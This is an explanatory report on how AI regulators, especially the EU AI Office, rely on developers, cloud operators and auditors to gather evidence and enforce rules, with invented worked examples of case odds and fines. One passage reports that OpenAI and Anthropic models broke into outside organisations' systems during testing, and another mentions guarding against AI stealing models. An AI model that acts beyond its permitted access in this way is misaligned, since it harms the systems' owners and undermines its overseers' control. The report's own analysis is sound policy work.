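# How AI regulators depend on developers' staff, cloud operators and auditors to enforce the rules, and how that dependence can be reduced

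## What a regulator needs from others to enforce AI rules

Governments have begun to write binding rules for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, requires these companies to assess and reduce the dangers their models pose and to keep the authorities informed. The regulator, a public body with legal power to enforce such rules, has almost none of what it needs for a case. The developer (the company that trains and offers the model, called the "provider" in EU law) keeps the documents, employs the people who understand the model and controls the model itself. Another company often owns the computers. The regulator needs several of these parties to act before it can prove a breach of the rules or end one.

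Regulators in other industries depend on companies too, but usually less. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into a wall with dummies inside and publishes the measurements. Most leading AI models can't be bought like a car, because customers buy only answers from a model that stays on someone else's computers. The strongest versions may not be on general sale at all. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, opened its Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners in September 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

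### How companies make and serve a model

Developers train a model on enormous amounts of text, images and computer code. Their engineers run software that makes the model predict pieces of this data, measures how far off each prediction was, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After a vast number of repetitions, these numbers, called weights, settle into a useful pattern. For practical purposes the weights are the model, since anyone who has them and enough computers can run it. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. Staff then test the model, and often use it inside the company for a while before any customer can.

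All this takes a data centre with tens of thousands of specialised chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that few companies can pay for one up front, so developers often rent from cloud operators. These include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Developers and cloud operators are not always independent of each other. Some developers run their own data centres, and others had exclusive partnerships with a cloud operator when Heim and colleagues wrote. Google both develops models and sells cloud computing.

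Serving the finished model also requires computers. The operator loads copies of the weights onto chips, and users send questions to the model through an app or an API (an interface for other companies' software). Users receive answers but not the weights, so the developer can log what people ask, block some requests, and close an account or the whole service. The developer gives up that control with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and run copies on machines the developer doesn't know about.

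Different parties hold the evidence a regulator needs for a case. The developer has by far the richest records, including training logs, test results, internal safety assessments and incident reports. The cloud operator has less. Heim and colleagues note that it holds at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. They think this is probably enough to tell whether a large job is training or serving a model and how much computing it used. Unless the operator looks directly into the customer's code and data, it cannot tell what data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

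Most of the people who understand a model work for its developer, and a small number work at outside testing firms, universities and government institutes. The developer keeps the weights on its own machines or on rented ones. The developer can shut the model down by closing the service, and the cloud operator can do so by cutting off its computing power. Nobody can completely shut down an open-weight model that is in wide circulation.

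### Which public bodies can compel

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only body that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, while national authorities handle most other AI systems (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). General-purpose models are those that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require changes, take a model off the EU market and impose fines. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, counts these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over advanced AI.

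The EU's AI Office has chosen to be slow in using its formal powers. The European Commission describes its ongoing "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the first tool of choice, and before August it announced that it would continue and, if anything, intensify them. It sent its first formal information requests in late August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. It also summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to move from requests to evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

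The federal body that tests models in the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a government evaluator with no enforcement power. The government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. As of November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that its staff had recently received instructions to report informally to a White House office. The rules for its work are also hard for outsiders to see, because the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

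Binding American law applies to AI models through state legislation and federal export controls. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 places duties on the developers of very large models. The Commerce Department administers export controls, and in June 2026 the US government used temporary export restrictions to bar foreign users from two Anthropic models.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is another, stronger government evaluator. The government founded it in November 2023. In July 2026 it announced the institute's transfer to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government (Cabinet Office fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*). Developers give AISI models before release under voluntary agreements. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way, but note that it cannot legally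 compel a company to share anything.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the British institute until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, access returned after 17 days. It is unclear how much access the institute lost in the meantime, because it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release and ministers never confirmed a wider loss. In October it was evaluating the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still conceded in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be realistic about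 how long any arrangement lasts.

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that AISI "is not a regulator". It found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or action when government and company assessments of a danger differ. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the MPs want a new statutory regulator separate from the institute, which Britain does not yet have.

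Most countries are closer to Britain than to the EU. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer, including the EU. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires model developers to undergo evaluation, and almost every body that evaluates models lacks the power to act on its findings. Legal power may not be enough either. Schwab and colleagues discuss analyst Anton Leicht's argument that enforcement against the leading developers is politically fragile even for the EU, and that international agreements cannot bind a US government that treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic necessity.

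### The tasks of a case and who has to help

An enforcement case runs through six tasks, roughly in order. A regulator can skip some or return to earlier ones.

| Task | What the regulator needs | Who has to help |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that something may be wrong | Notifications, incident reports, tips, records of computer use | The developer, individual employees, cloud operators |
| Question the developer | Documents and truthful answers | The developer's managers, lawyers and engineers |
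| Test the model | Access to the model and people able to design the tests | The developer, independent experts, government evaluators |
| Audit the developer's practices | An independent check against a standard | Outside auditors, and the developer that lets them in |
| Stop the model | Someone who can close the service or cut off the computers | The developer's technical staff, cloud operators |
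| Punish the breach | Evidence from the earlier tasks, turnover figures, a company within legal reach | The developer's accountants, the courts, sometimes foreign authorities |

The developer appears in every row. It is both the party under investigation and the main source of evidence, which is unusual even in business regulation. The last task also depends on others. The Commission can fine developers directly, without a national authority, but a fine requires proof, and that proof depends on how much others helped with the earlier tasks.

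Help can fail in three ways. **Refusal** means the helper never gives it. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data had also stayed out of the AI Office's informal dialogues. **Withdrawal** means the helper stops giving it, as when the British institute lost its customary early access in September. **Inability** means a law or technical limit prevents the helper from assisting, willing or not. For example, under the June export restrictions, Anthropic could not have opened the two models to a foreign evaluator without an exemption.

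It can be hard to tell whether a company is unwilling or unable to cooperate. Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the British institute, and explained only that the model was available to a set of US organisations. From London this looked like Anthropic's first refusal to submit a model to the institute before release. If the company was following the White House's request, as Mint's account suggests, it was closer to being unable to comply, though a request is not a law. The difference matters because the threat of a fine may persuade an unwilling company, but will do little to one whose own government has forbidden it to comply. In that case the regulator has to negotiate with the other government.

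### Intermediaries and gatekeepers

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (2017), by the law professor Kenneth Abbott and the political scientists David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal, adds a third party to the usual model of regulation, in which one party makes rules and another must follow them. The paper defines an intermediary as any actor that works with a regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect how the target of the rules behaves. An intermediary may supply expertise, monitor the target, or help put the rules into practice. Intermediaries also have interests of their own, so the paper extends to them the old worry about "capture", in which an industry bends its regulator to its own ends. The obvious case is an auditor who hopes the company under audit will hire them again next year.

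Governments often require private companies to help enforce rules on their customers. Heim and colleagues give the examples of airlines, which must verify passengers' identities, keep records and deny boarding in certain cases, and banks, which have comparable duties against money laundering. They propose similar duties for cloud operators. But unlike an airline checking its passengers, an AI developer with its own data centre would be checking itself, because it is both the operator and the customer. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover these developers too, but a legal duty alone would not provide an independent check.

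In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman defines a gatekeeper as a private party who can disrupt wrongdoing by withholding cooperation from the wrongdoer, such as an accountant who refuses to sign or a banker who refuses to sell the shares. He argues that making gatekeepers liable is sensible only if four conditions hold. Ordinary penalties must be too weak to deter serious misconduct, and gatekeepers must lack sufficient reasons of their own to prevent it. They must also be able to stop the wrongdoer reliably, whatever alternatives the market offers, and to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

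Reliability is the hardest condition to meet for AI. A cloud operator that cuts off a developer achieves little if the developer can move to another operator, to its own machines or to a country with looser rules. The other conditions look easier to meet, at least for the largest training runs, which few customers can afford and which are difficult to hide from the cloud operator that bills for them.

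Together, the two theories imply that a third party's power to withhold cooperation makes it both useful as a gatekeeper and dangerous to the regulator. A cloud operator can refuse to serve a developer who breaks the rules, but it can also refuse to hand over that developer's records. Other governments can use this power too. In September the White House treated two American developers much like Kraakman's gatekeepers, except that it wanted them to keep out a British public institute.

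### Why states rely on others anyway

No government owns everything it needs to enforce AI rules, and there are good reasons for this. The first is that a developer's engineers know things about their model that no outsider could reconstruct quickly. Useful expertise is also spread well beyond the developers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes how CAISSI worked with the private company Scale AI on a test of 600 chemistry questions, which measures how far models assist with work that could serve good or bad ends. Experts selected the questions, and doctoral-level reviewers checked them. The EU has a standing panel of independent scientists to advise the AI Office for much the same reason.

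Cost also limits how independent a regulator can be. Heim and colleagues estimate that the large computing jobs that concern them cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars each, or more. CAISSI's whole budget is $10 million a year. A public body can run useful tests for far less than it costs to train a model, but it cannot afford to duplicate the industry's capacity to avoid relying on its help.

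Cooperation from developers has also let regulators learn more, and sooner, than if they had waited for full legal powers. The AI Office received information from developers for a year before it could punish anyone for withholding it. The British institute has found faults in models before their public release, without waiting for a statute that Parliament has yet to pass.

The organizations a regulator relies on also often have their own reasons to help. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support. In Europe, developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice can expect more trust from the Commission, and Christoph notes that those who don't sign should expect more information requests.

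The weakness of relying on cooperation is that others tend to cooperate most when little is at stake. Heim and colleagues warn that developers have growing incentives to obscure what they report about themselves. The open letter that Uuk summarises complains that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them, for instance on computer use and test results. A regulator can rely heavily on others if it has another way to do the same task when the first helper fails. That fallback has to be independent of the first helper, because two helpers that answer to the same company or government may well stop helping at the same time.

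## Finding the points where one refusal stops a case

Regulators don't have the resources to arrange a fallback for every task, so they have to find the tasks where one refusal would end the case. They can do this before any case opens by recording, for each task, who must act, what law binds them, who pays or owns them, how quickly someone else could take over, and what a refusal would look like from outside.

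### Mapping the dependence

"Who must act" usually means a few people rather than a whole company, such as the engineer who controls the test accounts or the lawyer who approves what leaves the building. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems built from several components, found that developers, managers and other insiders play significant roles in those audits, probably because they have the necessary access. The parts an auditor needs to see may belong to different organisations, yet only a quarter of the audits discuss vendors' involvement. A regulator that writes only "the developer" on its map could also overlook a crucial supplier until halfway through a case.

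The entry on law should record how far each duty goes. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU AI Act requires companies to investigate after an incident but does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report their findings. When authorities have to ensure that a system leaves the market, they can ask third parties to restrict access to its API. Because a request is weaker than an obligation, the map should show whether each helper must act, may act or is forbidden to act. It should also cover the law of the helper's home country.

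Who funds or owns a regulator's own tools matters too. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined twelve African AI evaluation projects to see who controlled the computers, data, funding and access to models. They counted a resource as the evaluator's own only if the supplier could not withdraw it at will during the funded period. A research grant passed this test, but free credits from a cloud company counted only in part. Teams that designed their own tests but lacked full control of these resources reached partial independence at most, while the two that controlled both reached a high level. The sample is small, and Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions partly build in the result, because they treat the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The withdrawal test is still a good one for regulators to copy.

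The map needs a separate line for test design, because a regulator with access to a model may still have to wait for someone else to write the test questions. Adan and colleagues give the EU AI Office as an example of a body that ran tests others had designed, in a joint exercise of government institutes in 2025.

When the regulator estimates how fast a replacement could act, it should time the whole changeover, because an expert who is free tomorrow may still need three months of contracts and security checks before starting. Having several suppliers does not guarantee speed either. IrokoBench, one of the African projects, ran on time-limited credits from five providers, and its team had to apply separately for each set.

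Few helpers will refuse openly, since that invites a penalty. They are more likely to delay, give partial answers or slow down access. Outside evaluators who test models under voluntary arrangements already complain of inconsistent access, and Schwab and colleagues note that these evaluators get days rather than weeks. That may reflect a launch date more than any wish to obstruct. A single late reply does not prove obstruction, so the regulator should decide in advance what a willing helper would deliver and by when. It could base the deadline on how quickly the developer gives similar access to a large customer. If the helper misses the date, the regulator starts the fallback route without having to prove a motive.

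### A worked example

The case below and all its numbers are invented. A regulator suspects that a developer released a model that had failed the company's own safety tests. The last column gives the chance that each helper cooperates well enough, and soon enough, for the case to continue.

| Step and helper | What binds them | Who pays or owns them | Replacement | Refusal from outside | Chance |
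|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over test records: company lawyers | Binding request | Developer | Nobody else has the full set | Files arrive late, with gaps | 0.9 |
| Explain the records: engineers | Duty on the company only | Salary and company shares | Weeks, if a former employee will talk | Lawyers answer instead | 0.8 |
| Open the model for testing: technical staff | Binding order | Salary and company shares | Days, through a cloud operator | Two days' access on slow accounts | 0.7 |
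| Check safety practices: outside auditor | Contract only | Developer's fees | Months | Narrow scope, late report | 0.8 |
| Restrict the service: technical staff | Binding order | Salary and company shares | Days, through a cloud operator | Unexplained "technical problems" | 0.9 |

The case needs all five steps. If the outcome of each step doesn't affect the others, the chance of success is the product of the five:

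0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.363, or about 36%

Every helper will probably cooperate, and the case will probably fail.

Testing is the weakest step. Suppose the regulator can also test the model through a cloud operator that resells it to businesses, and that this works seven times out of ten whatever the developer does. Testing now fails only if both routes fail, so its chance of success rises to 0.91:

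1 − (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.91

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.91 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.472, or about 47%

Now suppose the cloud operator owns part of the developer, and that half of the developer's refusals also take the cloud operator out. The developer's route fails with a chance of 0.3. In half of those cases (0.15) the cloud route is gone too, and in the other half it works with its usual chance of 0.7:

0.7 + (0.15 × 0.7) = 0.805

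0.9 × 0.8 × 0.805 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.417, or about 42%

The fallback route is now half as useful. Adding more cloud operators with the same weakness would not solve the problem, because all of them would be unavailable at once in 15 cases out of 100. Testing could then succeed at most 85% of the time, and the whole case at most 44%. One fully independent route would do better than any number of operators that share the weakness.

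Strengthening a different step may even work better. An independent fallback for the auditor, also with a 0.7 chance of success, raises that step from 0.8 to 0.94 and the whole case's chance of success to about 43%, slightly more than adding the compromised fallback at the weakest step. Independent fallbacks at all five steps would raise the case's chance to about 76%.

### Why shared causes matter

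Engineers who design safety equipment face this problem when a single event disables both a part and the spare meant to back it up. They call this a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide the shared cause into two elements. The root cause is the basic fault whose correction would prevent a repeat. The coupling factor is the shared feature that exposes all the components to that fault, such as the same software, maintenance staff or location.

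The most common way to quantify this is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits a component's failure rate, λ, into an independent part and a shared part. The factor β is the shared part divided by the total, so β = 0.1 means that one failure in ten also disables the other components. In the worked example, β is 0.5 for the developer's refusals.

Even a small β matters a great deal when the components are reliable. Take two identical sensors, either of which is enough to shut down a plant, and let τ be the time between inspections. Rausand and Lundteigen give the average chance that both are out of action when needed as roughly

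[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

The first term covers separate failures that happen to overlap, and the second covers shared failures. With λτ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, separate failures contribute 0.000027 and shared failures 0.0005. Shared failures therefore make up about 95% of the total, even though only one failure in ten is shared.

The checklist in the international standard IEC 61508 gives values of β between 0.5% and 10% for industrial safety equipment, depending on the component. The worked example uses a much higher value, 50%, because engineers can choose their components and keep them apart, whereas a regulator has to work with companies already tied together by ownership and contracts.

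A regulator also has much less data than an engineer. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a database of failures at American nuclear plants that contains 164 common-cause events for 1997–2001 and only 13 for 2017–2020. They expect this shortage to make future estimates harder. Their starting estimates also vary by type of cause. When the cause is environmental, such as heat or debris, the chance that a failure spreads to other components is two to three times higher than the general figure. One overall β would hide such differences for AI regulators too, so it makes sense to consider each likely cause separately.

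The most far-reaching cause of refusal is a home government that forbids help to foreigners, as the US government did with its export restrictions in June 2026. Such an order can stop a developer, its cloud operator and its auditor from helping on the same day, even if all three are willing. It can also deprive the regulator of its experts. Schwab and colleagues note that METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced models under voluntary arrangements with developers, has a contract to support the EU AI Office's methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. A broad enough American ban could therefore cut the Office off from both a model and some of its help in testing that model.

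Ownership is a weaker but common link. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the stakes that two of Anthropic's cloud suppliers were due to hold after its stock market listing, generally without votes. They could not order Anthropic to resist a regulator, but they would share the loss if a ban hurt its business. They also earn fees on the Claude models they resell, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that sales through the cloud companies made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. A cloud operator that cut off such a developer at a regulator's request would therefore lose income.

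Financial interests link the remaining helpers in a similar way. The auditor hopes to be hired again, and staff with much of their wealth in company shares lose money if a fine or a ban lowers the price. This applies both to the engineers the regulator wants to question and to the technicians who would carry out a stop order, so two steps that look separate on the map could fail for the same reason. It is hard to know how much this would influence them, and some may cooperate anyway.

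To find these links, the regulator should read the map down its columns as well as along its rows. In the invented case, a cloud operator is the replacement at two steps, and company shares appear at three. The regulator can then imagine one event at a time, such as an export ban or a collapse in the developer's share price, cross out every helper that event would disable, and check whether any route is left.

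Rausand and Lundteigen recommend removing root causes, reducing what the components have in common, or both. Regulators will mostly have to reduce what their helpers have in common. The British institute could not prevent the White House's request in September, but a regulator can look for helpers in more than one country, and for some with no financial stake in the developer.

### Helpers who choose whether to cooperate

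A company chooses when to refuse, unlike a sensor that breaks. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this as a game. An AI vendor decides how open to be to inspection and how much to spend on reducing harm. A business customer then decides how closely to monitor the product, and the regulator can penalise the vendor only if there is evidence. In the model, the vendor meets only the visible minimum that customers require, because further openness costs money and makes detection more likely.

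Burnat and Davidson illustrate the result with numbers they chose themselves. The chance of harm is 0.37 when customers find it hard to switch vendors and there is no independent audit. It falls to 0.27 when switching becomes easier, and to zero when strong independent audits are added. The model covers a single vendor at a single moment, so the size of these effects means little. The useful point is that the vendor behaves better when the regulator can get evidence without the vendor's help.

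This suggests that the worked example undervalues fallback routes. A developer gains less by refusing if it knows the regulator can test its model elsewhere. If the cloud route raised the developer's chance of cooperating from 0.7 to 0.8, and stayed independent, the case would succeed about 49% of the time instead of 47%.

The figures can also be too optimistic if the developer is determined to resist. It needs only one successful refusal, so it will look for the step with no fallback. In the invented case that is probably the test records, which nobody else holds in full, even though that step has one of the best chances in the table. The regulator should expect less cooperation when the developer has most to lose. A chance of 0.9 based on years of routine requests is weak evidence of how the developer would respond to a request that could lead to a ban.

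A new legal duty with a serious penalty may make a reluctant helper reliable, or it may lead the helper to do the minimum and hire better lawyers. If one developer ignores a request without consequence, others may do the same. Engineers call this a cascading failure and distinguish it from a common-cause failure because one failure triggers the next. Using helpers with different owners and home countries will not prevent it, but acting promptly against the first refusal might.

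Multiplying the five chances also assumes that the steps are independent, although the same management may decide whether to cooperate at several of them. If any helper who cooperates at one step also cooperates at every easier one, the case succeeds whenever the step least likely to succeed does, which is 70% of the time rather than 36%. Shared causes therefore raise the chance that every step in a chain succeeds, but they make a fallback less useful. They also make failure more complete, because a developer that refuses to open its model may refuse everything else too.

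## Getting documents and truthful answers from the developer

In the invented case, only the developer held the full set of test records. A regulator in that position has to demand them, and a demand works only if the developer would be worse off staying silent or answering falsely than telling the truth. The EU's AI Office has one power to demand answers about models and a separate power, stronger in some ways, for products that contain them.

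### An Article 91 request, step by step

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the AI Office demand documents about general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, which carries the text as of July 2026, the Commission can ask for the documents that the Act already requires developers to write. These include technical documentation for models in general and, for the most powerful ones, records of how the developer assesses and reduces risks. The Commission can also ask for any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. It may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first.

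Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A reluctant developer can dispute the legal basis. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts a developer's own testing outside the AI Office's authority. A developer may also call questions about an older model premature, because developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor).

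The European Commission sets a separate deadline for each request under the procedural rules in its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). A developer that wants more time must ask before the deadline and give reasons, and the Commission then considers whether an extension would harm the investigation. If a file won't open, the Commission can treat it as never received, but it must give the sender a chance to fix the problem.

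The developer or its representative in the EU must answer, and a company does so through people with legal authority to represent it, such as directors. Lawyers may reply on the company's behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for what they send. No engineer has to sign anything, so the person who ran a failed safety test may never see what the company reports about it. Article 91 applies only to developers, so the AI Office cannot use it to demand the same records from a cloud operator or an outside auditor, which would be the obvious way to check an answer.

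The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to answer, or that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Missing a deadline counts as failing to answer. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Among secondary sources, Christoph puts the cap for ignoring a request at 1% or €7.5 million, but Mondaq gives those figures for false answers about AI systems, which come under a different article. For models, the cap is the same as for breaking the Act's main rules. A lower cap would have made hiding a breach cheaper than committing one openly. A developer may still gain by hiding a breach, because that makes it harder to prove.

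Before imposing the fine, the Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. Once the fine is imposed, the developer may challenge it before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Avoiding a fine by delaying is difficult, because the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose one, and each information request restarts that period, up to a general limit of ten years.

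### Simple requests and requests by decision

EU competition law has long had two kinds of information request. A company may ignore a simple request, but must not mislead the Commission if it replies. A request by decision is a formal legal act that the company must obey but can challenge in court.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act introduced the same distinction for AI systems, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* shows. An AI system is a product such as a chatbot, and the model is the component that generates the product's answers. The AI Office supervises systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, along with those inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

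Article 91 contains no such distinction, so every request about a model is binding. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office nevertheless titled its first requests "Simple request for information".

In practice the Commission seems to allow a second chance. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine if it stays silent. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini is stricter in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, calling refusal "finable on its own". Her reading fits the wording of Article 101, but a company that ignored a letter with "simple" in its title could argue in court that it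 thought an answer was voluntary. The Commission could prevent this by stating in each letter that the developer must answer and what the fine is for not answering, although Article 91 requires it to mention only the fines for bad answers.

The maximum penalties for a large company are as follows, with fines as a share of annual worldwide turnover:

| | Any request about a model | Simple request about a system | Request by decision about a system |
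|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 3% | Nothing | 3%, plus a daily penalty of 5% of average daily turnover |
| False or misleading answer | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Under the rules for systems, a company with something to hide that receives a request by decision risks a smaller fine by lying than by refusing. The rules for models avoid this flaw but have no daily penalty.

### The first requests, August 2026

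The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler). Mondaq's date of 29 August must be wrong, because Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent the requests that week. The error may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, on the last weekend of August, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes.

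The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen told Euractiv that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models, but not every developer, since the AI Office had already been in close dialogue with some. She said the Commission wanted to know:

- how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they respond to safety recommendations from outside
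- how they monitor the use of a model after release

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. The companies are spread across the world, according to The Star. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Some may have failed to do only one of these, so Mondaq's claim that all of them had done neither may be too strong.

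An AI Office official said in March that some smaller developers had been forthcoming during the voluntary phase, while larger ones had hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). This is one official's impression, but it fits the incentives, since large developers have more to lose from disclosure.

After their models broke into outside organisations' systems during testing, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission before they told the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. They also volunteered documents. Constantin, relaying Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The reports don't describe what was missing. A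 company that volunteers documents chooses what to include, so it can be quite cooperative and still leave out information the regulator needs. A formal request lets the regulator specify that information and makes leaving it out punishable.

### When delay pays

A hypothetical developer has an annual turnover of €20 billion. If it answered truthfully, it would have to withdraw a model that earns €2 million in profit a day, so it gains €2 million for each day it delays answering.

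The largest one-off fine it could face is 3% of turnover, or €600 million. A daily penalty at the maximum rate for AI systems would be 5% of its average daily turnover:

(€20 billion ÷ 365) × 0.05 = €2.74 million a day

That adds up to €500 million over six months and exceeds the one-off fine after 219 days. The table compares these penalties with what the developer gains by delaying, and includes a case in which the model earns twice as much.

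| Profit per day | Length of delay | Gain from delay | Largest one-off fine | Daily penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2 million | 6 months | €365 million | €600 million | €500 million |
| €2 million | 1 year | €730 million | €600 million | €1,000 million |
| €4 million | 6 months | €730 million | €600 million | €500 million |

If delay earns the developer €2 million a day, a six-month delay loses money under either penalty. A one-year delay is profitable under the one-off fine, because once the developer expects the maximum fine, further delay adds profit but no penalty. Under the daily penalty, the developer loses €0.74 million for each day of delay, so it does best to answer at once.

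A developer that gains €4 million a day by delaying still profits under both penalties. The daily penalty works only if the developer gains less than €2.74 million a day, which over a year is 5% of its turnover. A developer that expects to lose the entire European market if it answers honestly might well have more than that at stake.

The example overstates the deterrent effect of the one-off fine because it assumes that the developer will certainly receive the maximum. If the developer puts the chance of a €600 million fine at one in four, and otherwise expects none, the expected cost is €150 million and delay becomes profitable after 75 days. The Commission must also keep fines proportionate, and foreign governments may press it to hold back. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under another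 law. Daily penalties have weaknesses too. They run only from the date set in the Commission's decision, so the developer pays none for the months before that date, and the Commission may choose a rate below the maximum.

For models, the Commission can impose only the one-off fine. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payment" once, in a passage on how to calculate amounts, but it gives the Commission no power to impose one and sets no rate. The Commission can consider the length of a delay when it sets the fine, but the fine can't exceed the 3% cap. It can, however, impose daily penalties on suppliers of AI systems that ignore a request made by decision, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c* shows.

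The AI Office may have a way around this. It supervises a developer's own chatbot as a system, so it could issue a decision demanding records about the chatbot, backed by a daily penalty. Some of those test records might also be relevant to the model. The developer could object that the request was really about the model, and it is hard to predict how a court would rule. It would be simpler to amend the Act so that daily penalties also apply to requests about models.

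The Commission's experience in competition law suggests that daily penalties help but don't always work quickly. In July 2006 it imposed a €280.5 million penalty on Microsoft, or €1.5 million for each of 187 days, for failing to supply complete and accurate technical documentation that competitors needed. That rate was well below 5% of Microsoft's daily turnover. The Commission did not accept that Microsoft was fully complying until October 2007.

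### Clearview AI and fines without assets in reach

All these calculations assume that the Commission can collect the money. European regulators have had trouble collecting fines from Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells a facial recognition service to police forces. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

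The French authority, the CNIL, found that Clearview had only partially answered its questionnaire and had not replied to a formal notice. When it fined Clearview, the CNIL also ordered it to stop collecting data about people in France without a legal basis and to delete what it already held, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay after two months. Clearview sent no proof of compliance, and in 2023 the CNIL added €5.2 million in overdue daily penalties.

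Clearview has no office in the EU and said it had no customers there. It called the Dutch decision unenforceable, a claim with some basis because American courts generally don't collect fines for foreign governments. In October 2025 the Austrian campaign group noyb said that EU authorities had still found no way to enforce their fines and bans against the company, and filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Britain's case was also unresolved that month. A tribunal had cancelled a £7.5 million fine in 2023 for lack of jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal then sided with the regulator and sent the case back.

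A larger fine, or a daily one, would not have helped these authorities. A company that has no money in the territory and doesn't want to do business there can expect to pay almost nothing, however the fine is calculated. The leading AI developers, by contrast, have paying customers in Europe whom they want to keep. Some of the 30 or so companies that received copyright questions may be more like Clearview, particularly if they give away open-weight models and earn nothing in Europe.

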